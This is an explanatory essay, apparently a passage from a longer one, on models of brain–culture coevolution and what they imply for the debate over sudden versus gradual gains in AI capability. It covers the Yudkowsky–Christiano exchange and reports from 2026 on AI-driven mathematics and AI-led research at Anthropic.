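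In the model, the valley is hard to cross because copying at first yields less knowledge than learning alone, unless fidelity is almost perfect or the young animal can find an unusually knowledgeable adult. Suppose all animals have brains of size 50 and learn alone with 60% efficiency, so that each acquires about 30 units of knowledge. A young animal that copies its parent with 95% fidelity gets only 28.5.

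Muthukrishna and colleagues also started some simulations with animals that only copied. Since there was no knowledge to copy, animals that learned alone quickly took over. Once these had built up some knowledge, copying spread again, and brains shrank because copiers could acquire knowledge without working it out themselves. When nearly all the animals were copiers, brains began to grow again. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that this may help explain evidence that human brains have shrunk over the past 10,000 to 20,000 years. That seems doubtful, because the simulated brains shrank when a species switched to copying, and humans had already relied on copying for a very long time by then.

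### Conditions for runaway growth

The *cumulative cultural brain hypothesis* describes the conditions under which culture and brain size drive each other upward in this model, as they may have done in human evolution. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a species as having cumulative culture if an animal with an average-sized brain had less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring the average amount of knowledge on its own, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary. Most simulated species never met this criterion.

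Transmission fidelity mattered most. In runs that began with widespread copying, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of settings once fidelity passed about 0.85. In runs that began with animals learning alone, the threshold was close to 1. Many real animals already copy a little, so the realistic starting point lies between these two, and Muthukrishna and colleagues think it is nearer to learning alone. They also say that they may have exaggerated the threshold by making copiers risk missing the second round of learning. The model does not link these figures to any measurement of how well chimpanzees or children copy.

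They also set fidelity by hand for each run. The simulation therefore shows what high fidelity can lead to, but not how a species comes to have it. They suspect that evolution would raise it through better imitation, teaching and tolerance of onlookers, but they did not model this. That is a large gap in a theory of why humans, and not chimpanzees, developed cumulative culture.

Cumulative culture evolved most often when reproductive skew, meaning how unequally animals share in breeding, was low but not zero. The setting that controls how strongly breeding depends on knowledge was then around 0.01. At that value, an animal with 10 units more knowledge than its group's average is about 5% more likely than an average member to be the parent of any given newborn. At 1, it is twice as likely, and an animal with 10 units less than the average has almost no chance. With strong skew, selection quickly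 produced big-brained animals that learned alone, because that was the fastest way to gain an advantage while there was little to copy. Variation in the tendency to copy disappeared, and many of these populations died out. Muthukrishna and colleagues associate low skew with near-monogamy and shared care of the young.

Ancestors also had to be fairly good at asocial learning, since somebody has to discover what others copy. If they were too good at learning alone, copying had trouble spreading, but if they were poor at it, copiers had little to build on and ended up with smaller brains.

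The environment also had to reward knowledge, which means a high λ. Muthukrishna and colleagues say λ is high where a little know-how yields a lot of food, and low where food needs a lot of preparation before it is safe to eat. By that definition, larger brains are less likely to evolve where people rely on bitter cassava, Henrich's best example of accumulated knowledge. The researchers allow that a hard environment might favour larger brains because animals there need to know more, but their simulations mostly suggest the opposite.

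When these conditions hold together, knowledge supports larger groups, larger groups have more knowledge to copy, and selection favors brains that can store more of it. Brain size therefore still matters a great deal in this version of the cultural explanation, because a species needs a large brain to store the knowledge and needs the knowledge to meet the brain's energy demands. If copying became less accurate or knowledge disappeared, selection would shrink the brain again.

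In the model, larger brains are also better at learning alone, regardless of why they grew. A species that went through runaway brain growth would end up with both more culture and cleverer individuals, which fits the finding of Reader and colleagues that social learning and innovation rise together across primates. Because the two increase together, it may be impossible to separate how much brains and culture each contributed to human dominance.

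Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, found similar runaway growth in a rather different simulation. Their animals learn separate skills that each take up memory. Some skills help the whole group hunt, while others help an individual take a bigger share of the food. Runaway growth was more likely when both kinds existed, so the result doesn't depend on treating knowledge as a single quantity. But both models are built on the assumption that large brains have drawbacks but store useful skills, so their agreement is much stronger evidence that the feedback can work than that it happened.

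### Comparison with real species

Muthukrishna and colleagues compared correlations across their simulated species with those others had found across real primates. They grouped the simulated species by how often the species relied on social learning. The 20–66% group covers the range in which they place capuchins and chimpanzees, and it overlaps with the groups on either side.

| Correlation between | Under 50% social | 20–66% social | Over 50% social | Real primates |
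|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | −0.23 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brain size and juvenile period | −0.53 | −0.08 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Group size and juvenile period | −0.21 | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

The top two rows look good, but they are close to being one result. Field researchers count how often they see social learning, and they will see more of it in bigger groups. To imitate this, Muthukrishna and colleagues multiplied each species' tendency to copy by its group size. Among the species that mostly copied, the resulting measure had a correlation of 0.98 with group size, so it was almost bound to track brain size equally well. (The real figure of 0.69 also falls to 0.36 after allowing for the resemblance between related species.)

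The model matches real data on the juvenile period poorly. Among simulated species that rely mostly on copying, its correlation with brain size is 0.17, compared with 0.61 in real primates. For species in the range of capuchins and chimpanzees, the model gives no clear relationship, although most of the real data come from nonhuman primates. The mismatch arises partly because the simulated animals have no childhood of set length. Muthukrishna and colleagues used the chance of copying a non-parent in the second round as a stand-in, which they say resembles adolescence more than the whole juvenile period.

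They call the comparison qualitative because they chose a wide range of plausible settings and did not try to match the data. They therefore can't fairly be accused of tuning the model to fit. But the primate correlations were already known, and other theories predict some of them too.

*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions that the researchers, including Muthukrishna, took from the model before looking at the data. It covers octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, which have large brains for invertebrates but mostly live alone. In the 2018 simulations, species that learned alone could also evolve large brains if their environment was rich enough, and their brain size had little to do with how social they were.

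The team went through 3,933 papers and found comparable brain measurements for 79 species. Species that live on or near the seafloor, where food is richer and more varied, had larger brains for their body size than those in open water, by 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 1.07). Species that live in groups did not have larger brains than solitary ones (−0.26, interval −0.60 to 0.17).

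This result fits the model but is a fairly weak test of it, because other ecological theories would also predict the effect of habitat, as Basava and colleagues acknowledge. The model allowed for a weak, absent or negative effect of sociality, so only a clearly positive one would have counted against it. Animals that hardly learn from one another also can't be used to test the hypothesis's claims about culture. Whales and dolphins are more relevant because they do learn from one another. Basava and colleagues consider them consistent with the model, but the largest-brained species live in medium-sized groups, which a simple rule that bigger groups go with bigger brains would not predict.

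### Brains for managing other people

The best-known rival is the *social brain hypothesis*, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar developed in the 1990s. It holds that primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with life in large groups, where they must keep track of allies, rivals and who has done what to whom. The main evidence is that primate species with larger groups tend to have larger brains.

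The relationship between brain size and group size is weak or missing in many animals other than primates. Muthukrishna and colleagues argue that group size matters only where animals learn from one another, because a larger group then contains more to learn. Their model produces this pattern without assuming a direct link between brain size and group size, which is a point in its favour. But the primate evidence is disputed. Basava and colleagues cite research in which eating fruit predicted primate brain size better than group size did. If diet is the cause, one of the correlations the model explains best no longer supports it.

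The "Machiavellian" version of the social brain hypothesis holds that animals became cleverer in an arms race to outwit one another. *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) simulated males that invent and learn tricks for winning mates. Substantial mental abilities evolved within 10,000 to 20,000 generations. But because the males learn tricks from one another, Muthukrishna et al. and Markov and Markov regard the simulation as really a model of culture.

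In *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021) tested the two ideas against each other with 280 Vancouver children aged roughly three to seven. Each child divided four stickers between two baskets, a partner chose one, and the child kept the other. The child had first watched an adult play against the same partner. In some versions of the game, this revealed whether the partner was greedy, so the child could either copy the adult or use the information to win more stickers.

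Children went on copying through four rounds, even though it sometimes earned them less. Those who were better at understanding other people's minds copied fewer pointless actions, such as tapping each sticker twice, but they were no better at exploiting their partner. Baimel and colleagues, who include Henrich, take this as support for the cultural view. The evidence is suggestive at best, because children may assume that adults who demonstrate a game are showing them the rules, and what young children do first is not necessarily what made brains grow over two million years.

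### Brains for getting food

Other researchers think the difficulty of getting food was the main pressure. In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published a model that uses measurements of how much energy brains and bodies consume to predict brain size in kilograms. Simulated females use skill to obtain energy and divide it between growing brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. Human-sized brains evolved when 60% of the challenges the females faced involved getting food alone, 30% involved cooperating with a partner to get it, and 10% involved competition between groups.

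Social competition produced arms races in this model, but they did not settle at human-sized brains. Cooperation made brains smaller, because an animal could save energy by relying on its partner's skill. This result is a difficulty for Pinker's argument that cooperation and intelligence strengthened each other. However, the model's partners only pool their skills and don't teach each other, and teaching is the part of cooperation that matters most to him.

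In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), González-Forero followed the same model through evolutionary time and found that human brains could have tripled in size without direct selection for larger brains. In the model, an animal's fertility depends only on how many mature egg follicles it has, and its chance of survival is fixed, so selection can act directly only on follicles. Brains grow because the genes that lead to more follicles later in life also lead to larger brains. This result partly follows from how the model defines fitness. Larger brains are still useful in the model, because they give the animal skills for getting energy, which its body can use for follicles.

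González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, compared the model's results with fossils. The model reproduces adult brain and body sizes for six species of *Homo*, including modern humans, but the researchers had chosen the mix of challenges for each species to fit those sizes, which makes the match less impressive. The predicted growth towards adult size is a better test, and the results are mixed. The modern human trajectory fits the fossils fairly well. In the model, however, the brains of *Homo heidelbergensis*, a species that lived several hundred thousand years ago, reach full size much too early, and those of the earlier *Homo habilis* swing implausibly between 400 and nearly 1,000 grams.

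Human-sized brains evolve in this model only if, besides the right ecology, the returns to skill diminish slowly. Each gain in skill brings in less extra food than the one before, and González-Forero suggests that culture could slow this decline, since a skilled adult surrounded by accumulated knowledge always has something more worth learning. But the simulated females never learn from one another, so the model assumes the slow decline without showing that culture causes it. The 2018 model does include culture, but it measures brains in arbitrary units. Adding copying to the energy model would test whether culture produces the slow decline.

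## Does the cultural explanation undercut the argument for sudden AI gains?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is the best-known advocate of the discontinuity argument. He expects advanced AI to arrive abruptly and kill everyone. He debated the argument in a long written exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also expects very fast change, but with more warning (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

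Yudkowsky starts from the premise that natural selection can add only a small number of genes to a species in a few million years. Yet humans can do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, none of which helped their ancestors survive. Selection for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people happened to produce a brain capable of all three fields. He concludes that some designs for minds allow a small addition to open many fields at once, and that AI developers may come across one. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but have had far less than 10% of the human effect on the world.

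If the reasoning is sound, it shows that such designs exist, but not that developers will find one. It also gives culture a role. Yudkowsky says that building a nuclear plant took "some added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware", by which he presumably means, in large part, knowledge and habits of thought that people learn from one another. The more of the gap this learning explains, the less the change to the brain achieved by itself.

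In a 2018 essay, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth, so even a slow takeoff would transform the economy. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near its usual rate until one system suddenly ends the trend.

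### What evolution selected for

Christiano replies that natural selection was not improving chimpanzees at the skills that made humans dominant, because a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on inventing technology or accumulating culture. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at both could therefore go unmade for millions of years. Once those skills became useful for survival, progress looked sudden. He adds that selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation even when the group gains a lot. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage, so he expects them to make such improvements as they go.

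He also argues that the human case is only limited evidence that intelligence improves in leaps. Suppose that, for the reasons he gives, evolution had a 50% chance of producing a jump even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. Then a jump is at most twice as likely if intelligence normally improves in leaps. Someone who began by giving leaps a 25% chance should end up no higher than 40%.

Yudkowsky accepts that AI may follow a different path from evolution but objects that this doesn't make the path smooth. He calls Christiano's reasoning an argument from ignorance. He argues that to predict smooth progress, Christiano would have to explain how effort turns into ability and why that relationship is more gradual when developers do the work. Yudkowsky also denies that a system with 95% of the technology must have a similar share of the impact. He points out that the Wright brothers built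 prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aircraft that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

Christiano can weaken the evidence from chimpanzees without showing that AI progress will be smooth, and Yudkowsky is right that he hasn't shown this. If evolution would probably have produced a jump either way, the jump is weak evidence about AI, and the case for sudden gains has to rest on examples such as AlphaGo.

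### Could developers make the same mistake?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examines Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AI systems. He then considers why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching, and estimates how likely each of these explanations is to be the most important:

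- Cultural skills are of little use to a species with weaker general and social abilities (40%).
- Selection does not directly favour cultural skills in such a species (45%).
- Cultural skills are too complex for such a species to acquire (15%).

Christiano's argument depends on the explanation about selection, which Ngo considers slightly less likely than the other two combined. Ngo doubts it partly because animals have evolved other kinds of altruism, often by helping relatives first, and it is unclear why sharing knowledge could not have spread the same way. He supports the idea that culture was useless to less able species by citing Lewis and Laland's finding that small gains in copying accuracy can make traditions last much longer. If that idea is right, AI might also improve abruptly once it has the abilities that make some further skill worthwhile.

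The simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues give this explanation some support, because simulated copying rarely beats learning alone until there is plenty worth copying. But a company may easily get past a stage that evolution struggles with. Natural selection tends to eliminate a trait that leaves its owners worse off, whatever it might have led to later, while developers can spend years on a method that performs badly if they think it will eventually succeed. Cultural skills could therefore have appeared suddenly in evolution and still develop gradually in a laboratory.

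But developers also overlook good ideas. Ngo's example is neural networks, which most AI researchers dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of simple neural networks. He also suspects that nobody who had seen chimpanzees but never a cultural species would have predicted how much culture could do for them.

Ngo thinks modern AI makes such oversights more likely, because researchers leave most of a network's detailed design to the training process and don't understand the result very well. They may also have to train for something they can measure and hope that it generalises to the abilities they want. If an idea works better with more computing power, a developer who finds it ten years late will see a much bigger jump. He mentions evidence that jumps are rare in other technologies, but thinks AI differs from most of them in these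 respects.

One reader pointed out that Christiano seems to need favourable answers to both of Ngo's questions. If the answers are independent, with probabilities of 50% and 30%, he has a 15% chance of being right. Ngo replied that he had moved only slightly towards sudden gains, because he was rebutting an objection to one argument for the original claim. Others thought Ngo had the chimpanzee question backwards, since Yudkowsky's argument requires a simple change to have large effects. Ngo then restated the question as whether roughly 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for culture would have been enough. The percentages don't settle much, because readers disagree about which side a "yes" would help.

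### Learning that dies with the learner

Other critics of the discontinuity argument point out that when an animal dies, nearly everything it has learned disappears, and its offspring inherit only its genes. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection gets one chance to adjust the species. Even if culture saves only one ten-thousandth of that learning, it delivers more than 100,000 adjustments for every one from natural selection.

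On the cultural explanation, human capabilities jumped because culture preserved a vast amount of learning that had been lost with each generation, and AI development has no loss of that size to end. Developers usually train new models from scratch, but each leading model tends to use far more computing power than the one before. If each used ten times as much, reusing the computation from all earlier models would add only about 11% to the newest model's total.

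The figure of 100,000 depends on treating half a second of learning in one brain as equal to a generation of natural selection, which is very hard to justify. Many animals also already learn from their parents or inherit things other than genes. Leafcutter ants, for example, inherit their fungus. If passing on more knowledge brought such a large and easy gain, it is odd that these animals did not evolve to pass on much more.

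People who raise this objection suggest that the important event was the start of cultural evolution, when ideas began to spread between brains, last beyond the lives of the people who had them, and improve. A process like this can have a sharp threshold. Suppose 100 people know a technique, and each passes it on to an average of 0.9 people in the next generation. After 50 generations, the expected number who know it is about half a person. If each passes it on to an average of 1.1 people instead, the expected number is nearly 12,000.

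The cultural explanation may therefore only change where the discontinuity occurs. A small improvement in a species' ability to learn from others could still make an enormous difference to what it can do, although that difference would take many generations to appear. The long wait for farming suggests that this was the case for humans.

But a population can switch from losing knowledge to accumulating it only once. Humans did so long ago, and accumulating knowledge somewhat faster is a less dramatic change than starting to accumulate it. An AI system that learned slightly better than people would join a civilisation that already had science and industry, where it might resemble a brilliant colleague who could work in thousands of places at once. To pull ahead of people as people pulled ahead of other animals, AI systems would need to accumulate knowledge largely without people, or improve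 so quickly that people contributed very little.

### Human text and AI discoveries

AI already has one counterpart to culture in its training on human writing. Language models never had to cross Boyd and Richerson's fitness valley, because an immense stock of writing existed before anyone built them. Some critics conclude that AI won't repeat the human jump. They expect models to get steadily better at using a stock of knowledge that stays nearly fixed until AI adds significantly to it.

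The argument relies on Herrmann and colleagues' tests of apes and toddlers to claim that human advantages are mainly cultural, but those tests are weaker evidence than the argument needs. A large stock of text also doesn't guarantee gradual progress, since a new training method might suddenly let models use it far better. One obvious inefficiency to remove was that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, couldn't carry a new fact from one conversation to the next.

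In 2026 AI began adding to the stock of human knowledge. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open since 1946. A week later, human researchers adapted the method to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

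djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, points out that mathematics is cumulative, because a theorem stays proved. So in mathematics, at least, the stock of knowledge is no longer fixed apart from what humans add. The argument from human text may help explain why progress was fairly gradual before 2026, but its own exception now applies.

The October results still look more like the work of a very well-read individual than of a society. Leech and colleagues say that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which rules out teams of 10,000 AI agents. The week after the unit distance result is a better example of Tomasello's ratchet, but it was people who took the next step. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas in all 372 papers if they understood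 them. He adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI. That would be much closer to an AI culture, since AI systems would then both make the discoveries and read them.

Accumulating theorems may not be enough to keep mathematics progressing. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) worries that good open problems are becoming scarce. Anyone can make up new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most would teach mathematicians nothing. Similarly, Winters and Charbonneau's simulated societies stalled unless their problems kept changing along with their culture. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines mathematical progress stalling even though AI is superhuman at mathematics, though he does not predict this.

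AI research matters more for sudden gains than mathematics does, because progress in AI can produce better researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this research AI does. Anthropic reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means, roughly, that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervised. According to the Chinese-language report IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

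To get these figures, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how the company carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The striking rise over six months partly reflects the scale. If Claude improves steadily at tasks it already shares with people, many of them can pass from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time. The share of tasks that Claude leads also doesn't measure its share of the progress, since the remaining tasks may be the ones that limit overall progress.

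AI systems are now helping to build their successors, which chimpanzees and early humans could not do. Critics who reject the comparison with evolution have accepted that this could produce fast gains, but they argue that the history of apes is little guide to how fast those gains would be.

### Henrich on AI

In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (March 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used the cultural explanation to argue for sudden gains. An AI system can pass everything it knows to a copy without years of teaching. AI systems may also be able to communicate without words, and their population can grow as large as the supply of computers allows. Patel suggested that if humans pulled ahead of other primates because they were much better at social learning, AI could pull ahead of humans for the same reason.

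Henrich said that AI "holds great potential for expanding the collective brain", but that he had no strong opinions about how this would go. He worried that a population of AI systems might be too uniform. Many human innovations began as copying mistakes or chance meetings, and shocks such as pandemics and wars push societies in new directions. Patel imagined copying a successful company exactly, down to how its board makes decisions. Henrich replied that the copy might not suit the world a decade later, but that keeping many different versions could solve that.

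In his formula for Tasmania, perfect copying would stop skill from falling, but it would also stop it from rising, because there would be no lucky improvements. The formula uses the logarithm of the number of learners, so each additional learner helps less. Going from a thousand learners to a million roughly doubles the part of the formula that raises skill, and going from a thousand to a billion doesn't quite triple it. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, which would reduce the useful number of learners. The formula describes people imitating an expert, so it is only a rough guide to AI, but it gives no reason to expect a billion copies to be a thousand times better than a million.

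The internet provides similar evidence. It connected far more people than any earlier technology, and Henrich thinks it should have produced more innovation than it did. He suspects that people need to meet in person before they trust one another enough to share ideas, but he isn't convinced that this is the whole explanation. AI systems might not need such trust to share ideas.

Patel also suggested that, given Henrich's work, a powerful society of AI systems is more likely than a single, enormously powerful superintelligence. Henrich agreed, arguing that human achievements came from networks of minds working on problems over long periods. This counts against Yudkowsky's picture of one system suddenly outclassing everyone, though a network of AI systems inside one company could look much the same from outside.

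Henrich expects people to keep choosing which problems to solve, with AI as a tool. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, likewise treat AI more as a cultural and social technology than as a set of humanlike minds. They expect it to change how human culture evolves in unprecedented ways. If they are right, people and AI will add to the same body of knowledge, and it will be hard to tell which is advancing faster.

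In his last challenge, Patel returned to individual brains. Ants have evolved farming, livestock and division of labour, but he doesn't expect any amount of natural selection to get them to the moon. A larger population helps only if its members can understand what they need to learn from one another, and the same limit would apply to a population of AI systems.
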